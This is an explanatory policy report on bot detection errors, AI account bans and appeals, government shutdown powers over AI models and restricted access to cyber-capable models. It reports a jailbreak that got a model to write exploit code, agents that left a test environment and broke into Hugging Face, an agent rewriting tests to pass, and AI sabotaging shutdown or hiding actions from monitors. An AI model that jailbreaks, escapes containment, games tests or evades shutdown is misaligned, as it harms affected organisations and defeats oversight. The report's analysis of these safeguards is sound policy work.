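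Apple delayed its plan after the criticism and abandoned it in 2022. This shows that public pressure can stop an expansion of monitoring, at least where the company has published its design and customers can complain.

The objection applies only partly to AI developers. A prompt to Claude has already left the customer's device, so reading it on Anthropic's servers is a smaller intrusion than searching the photos on someone's phone. But a developer can change what its monitor looks for more easily than Apple could, because the monitor runs on its own servers and customers install nothing. A system that searches for cyberattacks could start searching for copyright infringement or political organising without any visible change.

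People can also put stored data to new uses even if the monitor stays the same. A court could not make Anthropic hand over a law firm's conversations when it kept none of them, but it could now demand the 30 days of records that Anthropic keeps. Customer-controlled storage helps because investigators would have to approach the law firm, which would then know about the request. It also lets customers see what the monitor flags, so a bank might notice if the alerts shifted from cyberattacks to something else.

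Bostrom disagrees with Abelson and colleagues about how much good design can achieve. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties and reveal only what an investigation needs, and he sees no fundamental barrier to building one. Abelson and colleagues also want to divide control, but they found no form of client-side scanning that would help the police substantially without putting law-abiding people at undue risk.

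Their more useful advice for ordinary defences is to build limits into the technology itself. Their example is a telephone network whose wiretapping equipment can handle only a limited number of taps at once. A government that took over the network could not listen to everyone, whatever its policy. A 30-day deletion rule is weaker protection, because the company that wrote it can lengthen the period. China's split identity records have a similar weakness.

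### Why a good detector blocks so many harmless visitors

Suppose a group of websites receives a million visits, of which 1% are harmful. Their detector blocks 95% of the harmful visits and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful visits and 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones.

Just over half of the blocked visits are harmless, even though the detector is right about 99% of harmless visitors. The reason is that there are so many more harmless visits for it to be wrong about. The proportion depends heavily on how common attacks are:

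| Harmful share of visits | Harmful visits blocked | Harmless visits blocked | Harmless share of all blocked visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

A site under heavy attack can justify a strict detector more easily than a site that is rarely attacked. If both use the same supplier's default settings, most of the visitors the rarely attacked site turns away may be harmless.

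The detector in this example may be better than real ones. If it caught only 55% of harmful visits, as DataDome did with the purchased traffic, it would block 5,500 harmful visits and still block 9,900 harmless ones. Ordinary bots may be easier to catch than the evasive ones in the test, so the 55% figure may slightly understate DataDome's usual detection rate.

Even so, the detector may save the sites money overall. Suppose a harmful visit costs a site $50 on average and a refused customer costs it $2 in lost profit. Blocking would save the sites $475,000 and cost them $19,800. This calculation leaves out the harm to refused visitors. Someone who cannot renew a prescription or apply for a job may lose far more than $2, but the site does not bear that loss and has little reason to count it.

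The numbers are much worse for a system like Bostrom's. If one person in a million were planning an attack, the same detector would catch about 7,600 of 8,000 plotters worldwide and flag about 80 million innocent people. Human officers would probably clear most of them, but only after looking into their lives. Bostrom suggests that if a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To meet even that standard without human review, the detector could flag at most about one innocent person in 10,000.

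### One mistake or ten

The harm also depends on whether sites make the same mistakes, as with the four firms' shared blocklist. Suppose each of the 990,000 harmless visitors wants to use ten sites. If each site judges visitors independently and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, about 95,000 people will lose access to at least one site, but practically nobody will lose access to all ten.

If the ten sites make the same decision about each person, 9,900 people lose access to all ten and no one else is affected. Sites can create this problem by hiring the same supplier, even if they never exchange lists.

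Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, found evidence that a harmless visitor's access to a website can depend on which company the website has hired to block bots. They visited 10,000 popular websites with automated browsers of the kind that privacy researchers use. Cloudflare's block rate was 37% and its rival Akamai's was 26%, while the rates for companies that do not switch on bot detection by default ranged from 0% to 16%. The visitors were all bots, so the results do not show how often people are blocked.

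They also tested how hard the blocks were to avoid. Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, has a "headless" mode that runs without a visible window. The header information the browser sends with each request caused three-quarters of the blocks that affected only this mode. Someone who falsifies that information can get past these blocks, so the blocks mostly stop people who are honest about using automation.

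Blocking researchers makes it harder to check on the defenders. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used automated browsers and found that 83% did not discuss blocking. They also cite earlier work in which such browsers missed up to 45% of the fingerprinting websites that real users encountered, partly because bot detectors blocked the browsers. Published studies may therefore understate how much websites monitor their visitors.

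### Who gets blocked

The measurements suggest that mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people, whereas the arithmetic so far is based on random mistakes. Venugopalan and colleagues tested the two detectors with several privacy tools. DataDome flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides a user's location by sending traffic through a chain of other computers. It also flagged 41% of 300 requests from Brave, a browser that disguises some details of the user's device. BotD flagged no requests from either browser.

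This test used only a few devices, but the disagreement between the detectors matters. A Tor user whom DataDome refuses can't fix the problem by trying again. She will probably be refused at every site that uses DataDome with similar settings, but not at sites that use BotD.

Internet addresses are scarce, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one, and some of those customers don't know they share it. If a website allows each address 100 requests a minute, a thousand customers sharing an address can each make an average of only one request every ten minutes.

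In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed measured the effect using Cloudflare's own data. Websites imposed rate limits on addresses shared by many users three times as often as on others, although a smaller share of the traffic from shared addresses appeared to come from bots (7% on average, compared with 13.1%). Sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia because North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago.

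Cloudflare's bot scores showed no similar bias, so the problem came mainly from limits that website owners had set. More data could reduce these mistakes, since Cloudflare can use its traffic records to recognise shared addresses and treat them more leniently. A small operator without those records may keep restricting a whole neighbourhood because of one person's misuse. People who use a virtual private network (VPN) also share addresses, but they can switch the VPN off.

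People who use less common browsers can lose access to websites when a security supplier doesn't recognise their software. TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* reports that Cloudflare was blocking some users of Pale Moon, Falkon, SeaMonkey and an older version of Firefox from websites. According to a thread called *CloudFlare* on Pale Moon's forum, the browser's developers expected a version due in July 2025 to pass the checks. Cloudflare was also preparing a programme for browser developers. Small browser makers thus had to adapt to one company's test, although nobody had given Cloudflare the job of deciding what counts as a browser.

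Cloudflare's *Supported browsers*, last updated in August 2026, warns that browsers and operating systems more than five years old may have trouble with its checks. It recommends upgrading, which may mean buying a new phone. It also suggests temporarily turning off privacy extensions that interfere, so a visitor may have to accept more monitoring to avoid being refused by mistake.

There is less evidence about disabled people. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of how blind people log in to websites, cites an earlier survey in which 20 users of screen readers (programs that read pages aloud) reported problems. These included badly designed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles visitors solve to prove they are human. The survey shows that the problem exists, but not how often it keeps people out.

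Cloudflare has redesigned its challenges to meet the strictest level of the web's accessibility guidelines. It shows visitors 7.6 billion challenges a day, up from 2.14 billion in 2023. Most challenges do not end in a refusal, but if one in a thousand wrongly did, people would be wrongly refused 7.6 million times a day.

A challenge is usually less harsh than a block, and Venugopalan and colleagues recommend one for visitors a site is unsure about. The site can save the result in a cookie to avoid repeating the challenge. But people who delete their cookies for privacy will face more challenges, and an honest shopping agent cannot prove that it is human. Cloudflare's planned anonymous tokens might help such an agent.

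### What a wrongly excluded person can do

Cloudflare writes its advice on failed challenges for website owners, so a visitor who fails one may have to ask the owner for help, but the site's contact page may be behind the same check.

Users of AI services have a clearer route to appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells people with banned accounts to log in and fill out a form, which the company's own Safeguards team reviews. Anthropic promises a reply "as soon as we can" but sets no deadline. Many banned users can export their data while they wait.

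Anthropic also publishes how often appeals succeed. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and Anthropic's report for the previous half-year:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

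Successful appeals rose about twenty-five-fold, much faster than bans. The totals show that appeals can overturn bans, but not whether Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them.

The number of mistaken bans is harder to estimate. The 42,000 overturned in early 2026 are a rough minimum, equal to about 0.4% of all bans in that period. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal and many banned accounts may be fakes created in bulk. An outside reviewer could narrow the range by checking a random sample of unappealed bans.

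## Quarantine and shutdown powers

An account ban is one of the narrowest forms of quarantine because it stops only one customer. Someone who wants to stop a dangerous agent can also revoke a credential, withdraw the model the agent runs on, or shut down the data centre that houses the model.

Suppose an agent sent to buy a kettle starts opening strangers' orders. If the shop cancels the agent's access token, the agent can no longer enter the customer's shop account but can keep running elsewhere. If OpenAI suspends the customer's OpenAI account, she loses every agent she runs there. If OpenAI withdraws the model, every customer who depends on it loses it too. If a government closes the data centre, it may also cut off a hospital's records and a payroll service hosted in the same building.

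A wider measure can be less effective than a narrower one. A large developer runs its models in many data centres, so closing one might not stop the agent. A credential can also matter more than a model if enough services require it, as might happen with the Chinese registry's credential.

The power that a quarantine gives its operator depends on who decides, on what evidence, how widely the decision applies, how long it lasts and what appeal there is. In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two of the world's most capable models, a case that can be judged by these standards.

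### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted defenders. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department on 12 June.

The order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

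Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the letter behind the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, specifically its emerging technologies power, which an export control expert said the department had never used. Anthropic complained that the letter did not give specifics of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name who might misuse a model without explaining what made the misuse possible.

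The specific concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that other companies had also warned the government. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

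Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would block all new frontier models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it also objected to the procedure and wants one set out in statute and based on technical facts.

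More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government worried mainly about who was using the models, because it could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

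The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic also promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

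### Whether the directive was justified

The government had some good reasons to act quickly. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and nobody could be sure that the jailbreak Amazon had found was the worst one. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and by the end of it Anthropic had a better defence against the technique.

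But the public evidence of an emergency is weak. Anthropic later tested other models on Amazon's exploit and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If other models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

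The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy, and it barred a Canadian nurse who used Fable 5 to draft letters. The government could instead have asked Anthropic to block more cybersecurity requests until it had fixed the problem. Fable 5 already passed such requests to an older model, and a stricter filter eventually settled the dispute.

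The withdrawal harmed defenders too. Axios reports that losing the models stunted American allies' cyber capabilities. A shutdown can therefore make people less safe, even when the government's fears about a model are sincere.

Export control experts doubted that the order was lawful. They told Reuters that the export regulations do not cover remote access, which is how customers mostly use AI models. No court ruled on this before the controls ended. Anthropic had good reason to negotiate, since a lawsuit could have kept its best models offline for months and the company had just filed confidentially to go public (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The right to sue is a weak check on a shutdown if the company can't wait for a ruling.

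The terms of the settlement went well beyond one jailbreak. Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to future models, dedicated staff, and significant computing power for testing and research. Much of this continued earlier cooperation, and some of it is probably good for security. But Lutnick could keep the models offline until he was satisfied, which put him in a strong position to ask for more. Fortune (2026) reports that he described the talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a much looser standard than fixing a security flaw.

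Such a power can influence companies it has not been used against. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal, but the company complied without an order. Pettit's account of standby control would predict this, because Lutnick had already shown that he could take a competitor's model offline on a Friday evening.

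The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. There is no public evidence that the June order was retaliation, and the pressure on OpenAI suggests a wider policy. But a bad motive is hard to rule out when an official can act without giving detailed reasons.

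### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the government a clearer power to shut down AI systems. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate system, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in 2026, because the model earned nothing in 2025. The secretary could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions every year.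 The same provision would let a later secretary extend the power to much smaller companies.

An order requires a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
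- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. The fourth, loss of control, could be very common. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to repair some software so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead. The agent would be pursuing a goal nobody intended, so the episode might count as a loss of control. A secretary who read the definition this way could find an incident at almost any large developer. The main limit on the secretary's power would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident.

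In other ways the definition is narrow. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the problems with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the definition might not cover either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Amazon's researchers were also testing when they found their jailbreak.

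OpenAI's critics could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. The courts would have to decide whether that argument works. The gap may be unintentional, because the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. It would have 60 days to go to court, and if it ignored the order for all of that time, it could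 owe up to $1.2 billion.

The company could also ask the secretary to reconsider. It has 48 hours after receiving the order to petition, and the secretary then has five days to decide. The model stays off in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply by the deadline, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. The company could therefore lose a week's business without being told why its arguments had failed.

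Under the bill, only the company could ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. A hospital that relied on the model might try to sue under general administrative law, but it would first have to persuade a court to hear the case.

The bill sets no time limit on orders. The secretary has to report each one to Congress, but does not have to renew it or show that the danger continues. Information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. Some of it would be useful to attackers, which is a reason for secrecy, but the exemption would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was reasonable.

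The bill requires a company to be able to suspend any individual user's account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's own terms of service. The secretary could order the company to use this ability only after a covered incident, but a violation of the terms of service can be as trivial as sharing a password. The bill gives the owner of a suspended account no right to see the evidence or to appeal.

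As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse and have to be reintroduced. Its prospects may be better in the next session, because House Democrats will be in the majority and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. The bill would not prevent another order like the one in June, because it does not change export law.

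### The British proposal

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to add a shutdown power to the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the proposal. Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs also signed the amendment.

UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) is a clause that would let ministers make regulations allowing them to shut down an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. This test is much harder to meet than the American bill's definition of a loss of control. The clause would also cover a human attacker who used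 AI as a tool.

The minister would have to give Parliament reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate. A data centre could not reopen until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. A closure would have no time limit, so it could last as long as the government remained unsatisfied.

The clause also provides for appeals to the High Court, which could cancel the government's requirements and order compensation. This right is attached to a secondary power, which the government uses when it believes an operator has broken the preparedness rules, for example by failing to install shutdown equipment. The clause does not mention an appeal against the original shutdown order, so it improves on the American procedure less than it first appears to. An operator could still ask for judicial review, as people can with most government decisions, but the hospital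 that rented machines in the same building has no special way to challenge the order and no promise of compensation.

MPs debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the loss of Fable 5 as evidence that a foreign decision could disrupt British public services. A British shutdown power would not have helped, because the government could not have used it to switch an American model back on. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the same criticism.

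Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then tabled a version of the clause in the House of Lords. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to AI companies and adds prison terms of up to two years for failing to meet them. It was still a proposal in late August and does not appear to have become law since.

### Shutdown by the developer

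Developers already shut down their own systems without being ordered to, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also plans to let automated systems shut down its models without waiting for a person.

Automated shutdown makes sense when hundreds of agents can act at once, but the harm from a false alarm depends on how much each shutdown covers. Suppose a monitor watches a million agent sessions a day and raises a false alarm in one in 10,000, or 100 a day. If each false alarm pauses one session, 100 customers have to restart a task. If any one of them could take the whole model offline, customers would hardly ever be able to use it. It is therefore reasonable to let software pause a single session but require a person's approval for anything that affects thousands of users.

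A developer can monitor its agents better than any official can, and it can act within seconds. However, it loses money when it stops a popular model, so it may be too slow to believe an alarm. It has the opposite incentive with a single account, because one subscription is worth little and a mistaken ban costs the developer much less than an attack it failed to stop. Left to themselves, developers may suspend too many small customers and withdraw too few models.

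### The case for a central power

A runaway agent can harm people who have no contract with its developer, as one did to Hugging Face. A government can take those people into account when the developer does not. It can also act when several developers are involved, or when a developer's staff dismiss a warning, as OpenAI's did in June.

Supporters of the American bill add that no law now guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, argues that just as brakes let cars go faster, customers will trust powerful agents more if somebody can stop them. This is a persuasive reason to require a working shutdown switch, but a weaker reason to give a cabinet secretary control of it, since customers might be just as reassured if the developer controlled it.

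A central authority also can't use a shutdown power until it knows which model to stop. In July nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered the right model to stop, because nobody knew whose agents were carrying out the attack. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Under the American bill, it would have had until 4 August to report a covered incident. A shorter deadline would probably help the government stop an attack more than a larger penalty would.

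### The case against it

Critics of the June order mostly objected to the government's discretion, but attackers may also want to use a central switch. If a single official can stop a model that hospitals and banks rely on, a criminal who forges that official's order can cause the same outage without breaking into the model. A competitor or a foreign government could also give the official misleading evidence. The British clause would require secure communication channels and regular exercises, which would help against forgery but not against misleading evidence.

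The chair of the British Parliament's national security strategy committee made a similar point about foreign equipment. He told the Commons that Norway and Denmark had realised that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, and he thought someone could have used them to disable whole transport networks. A country that relies on American AI may have much the same worry about Washington cutting off its access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American government's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

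This distrust could make the power less useful. If foreign companies move to models that Washington cannot switch off, Washington will be unable to stop the dangerous agents that run on them. A series of unexplained orders might change many companies' plans, even if a single order does not.

Open-weight models are already largely beyond these powers, because a developer ordered to shut one down can't stop the copies people have downloaded. In August, Lieu told CNBC that closed models were already hacking other companies (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), which is a fair reason to start with closed models. The British clause is broader, since it would let a minister close a data centre that was running an open model. But the attacker could move to a data centre abroad or run a smaller model at home.

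A shutdown power could still prevent the worst attacks for as long as open models are less capable than closed ones. The June case is a poor example of this benefit, because much weaker models could reproduce the behaviour that alarmed the government.

### Lessons from botnets

Governments have some experience of shutting down harmful software on a large scale without giving an official such wide discretion. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. To dismantle one, the police may have to send commands to thousands of computers belonging to innocent people.

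In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the US government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. When an infected computer contacted the servers, it now received a command to stop the malicious program. Within about ten days, the number of daily contacts from American computers fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. The first order was temporary, and the government had to return to court to continue. It also asked owners for written consent before removing the program from their machines.

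The procedure has become more routine since 2016, when a change to the federal rules allowed one judge to issue a warrant for infected computers in many parts of the country. The FBI used such warrants against PlugX, a program that hackers working for China had installed on computers around the world. Between August 2024 and January 2025, it obtained nine and deleted the program from about 4,258 American computers. The FBI first tested the deletion command to make sure it would not affect anything else, and notified owners through their internet providers.

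These operations had limits that the June directive lacked. An independent judge saw written evidence beforehand, each warrant named a particular program and soon expired, and the FBI had to go back to the judge for more time. Court approval can also be fast, since American judges can approve urgent warrants by telephone.

A judge can still approve a bad order. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of 22 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose service criminals were using to direct botnets. The judge heard only from Microsoft. Microsoft meant to block the criminals and let other traffic through, but its systems failed, and millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly taken part.

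Botnets are also an easier case than AI models. Hardly anyone wants PlugX on their computer, so deleting it takes nothing from the owner. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and most of them were using it for harmless work. A model shutdown is closer to the No-IP seizure, because it takes a useful service away from everybody to stop a few people from misusing it. A shutdown therefore needs more safeguards than a botnet warrant.

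| Measure | Who decides | Evidence required | Who loses access | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban by Anthropic | The company | A breach of its rules, as it judges | One account holder | Until the company reverses it | To the company's own team |
| Revocation in China's identity system | The State Information Center, at an agency's request | Unsettled | Every agent a person has bound | Unsettled | None known |
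| June 2026 directive | The commerce secretary | None published | Foreign nationals on paper, everybody in practice | Open-ended; lasted 18 days | Negotiation, or a lawsuit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | A covered incident | Up to every user of a system | No limit | For the company only |
| British clause | A minister | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk | Up to everyone who relies on a data centre | No limit | Judicial review |
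| Botnet warrant | A judge, at the FBI's request | Written evidence of a crime | The botnet's controllers | Days or weeks, renewable | To a court, usually afterwards |

### Testing the safeguards

Requiring two bodies to agree is one way to limit a shutdown power. Suppose an official would approve one in ten unjustified shutdowns and a judge would approve one in five. If their mistakes are independent, one unjustified shutdown in 50 goes ahead. But either of them can also block a justified shutdown. If each wrongly rejects one in 20, together they block nearly one in ten.

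The two bodies must also be independent in practice. The American bill's duty to consult two other officials adds little, because all three serve the same president and neither of the other two has a veto. A judge is more independent but may defer to the government on national security. To reduce that risk, the judge could also hear from the developer, as the No-IP case suggests. In June, a judge could have asked an expert to try Amazon's prompts on Haiku 4.5, and would have learned within hours that the jailbreak exposed nothing unusual.

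Waiting for a judge could be dangerous if an attack is under way. A law could solve most of this problem by letting one official order a 72-hour pause and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The order against Anthropic would then have expired on the Monday evening unless the government had produced its evidence. The talks might still have taken weeks, but in the meantime Anthropic would have had either its models online or a judge's reasons for keeping them offline.

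If orders expire, a dangerous model could come back online because a court was slow. But expiry does not force anybody to restart a model, so the risk arises only when the developer wants to restart and the government can't persuade a judge to stop it. OpenAI, for example, would have kept its prototype offline in July whether or not an order had expired, since the prototype had just taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A law could reduce the risk further by letting the judge extend an order for a few days while considering the evidence.

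A government could also keep renewing a short order. Renewal can be legitimate, as the FBI needed nine warrants for PlugX, but it is a sign of abuse if the judge approves each request without examining it. Requiring new evidence for each renewal, and publishing as much of it as is safe, would make such approvals harder to hide.

The protection users need depends on the measure. If a government department has a company suspend someone's account, that person should be able to learn the reason and challenge the suspension before someone independent of both. This would be practical because each case concerns one person and a limited set of records. This protection would matter most to a journalist or activist whom an official might want to silence.

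Individual appeals would not work if hundreds of millions of people lost a model at once. Most of them would find a substitute more useful than a hearing. The American bill asks the department to consider moving users to a backup or an earlier version, and Anthropic's customers could still use its older models in June. A hospital that can't safely switch could have a right to apply for a temporary exemption, which a judge could grant without restoring the model for everyone.

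The developer is not a reliable advocate for its users, because their interests differ. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 back quickly, and it accepted a filter that interrupts harmless coding work more often. That may have been good for the company and even for most customers, but the programmers whose requests the filter blocks had no part in the talks.

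## Restricted access to the strongest defensive models

When the US government let Mythos 5 return in June, it chose which organisations could use the model. Developers make similar choices without a government order when they run restricted access programmes, which give their strongest security models only to vetted users. The developer therefore decides who may defend themselves with the best tools.

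### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud division, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

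Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and change and which volunteers often maintain. The Linux Foundation received part of the money. Its head, Jim Zemlin, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that maintainers needed free access because the best security tools should not belong only to "the few with the cash and the headcount".

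In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

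In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program. As of early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised practice attacks | Authorised practice attacks on systems such as power grids |
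| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews applications | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

An independent researcher can now apply with a paid subscription, a passport and possibly a live selfie. Organisations need secure logins, and the two higher tiers also require background checks. Members without an exemption must also let Anthropic store their conversations. These conversations may describe flaws that a member has not fixed yet, which would make the stored records valuable to a thief.

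What users can do with a model depends heavily on their access tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access. Defense Access is meant to block attacks, so the 46 blocked tasks should not be counted as lost defensive work. But a company that wants to test its defences by attacking them needs Red Team Access.

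### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's equivalent programme is Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) described three levels of access. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits a known flaw. Vetted defenders could get that code from the same model to check that a repair worked. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would also run the attack on a live test server, and OpenAI offered it only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

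Members had to use phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI monitored members for misuse, and its safeguards still blocked work such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

OpenAI has since reorganised its programme. In August it added Blue and Red tiers to its security project, Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers. To use it, an organisation must belong to Daybreak Red and get separate approval for the model, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red members.

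In the spring, OpenAI's programme was broader than Anthropic's. By October, Anthropic was offering its Mythos models to individuals, while in November OpenAI gave its newest security model to only a select few. How widely a company shares such models seems to depend a good deal on how new they are.

### The head-start argument

A model that can find a flaw for a software owner can find the same flaw for an attacker. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has an advantage, because the owner has to repair every flaw to prevent an attack that needs only one. If the owner gets the model several months earlier, she can repair many of the flaws before anyone exploits them.

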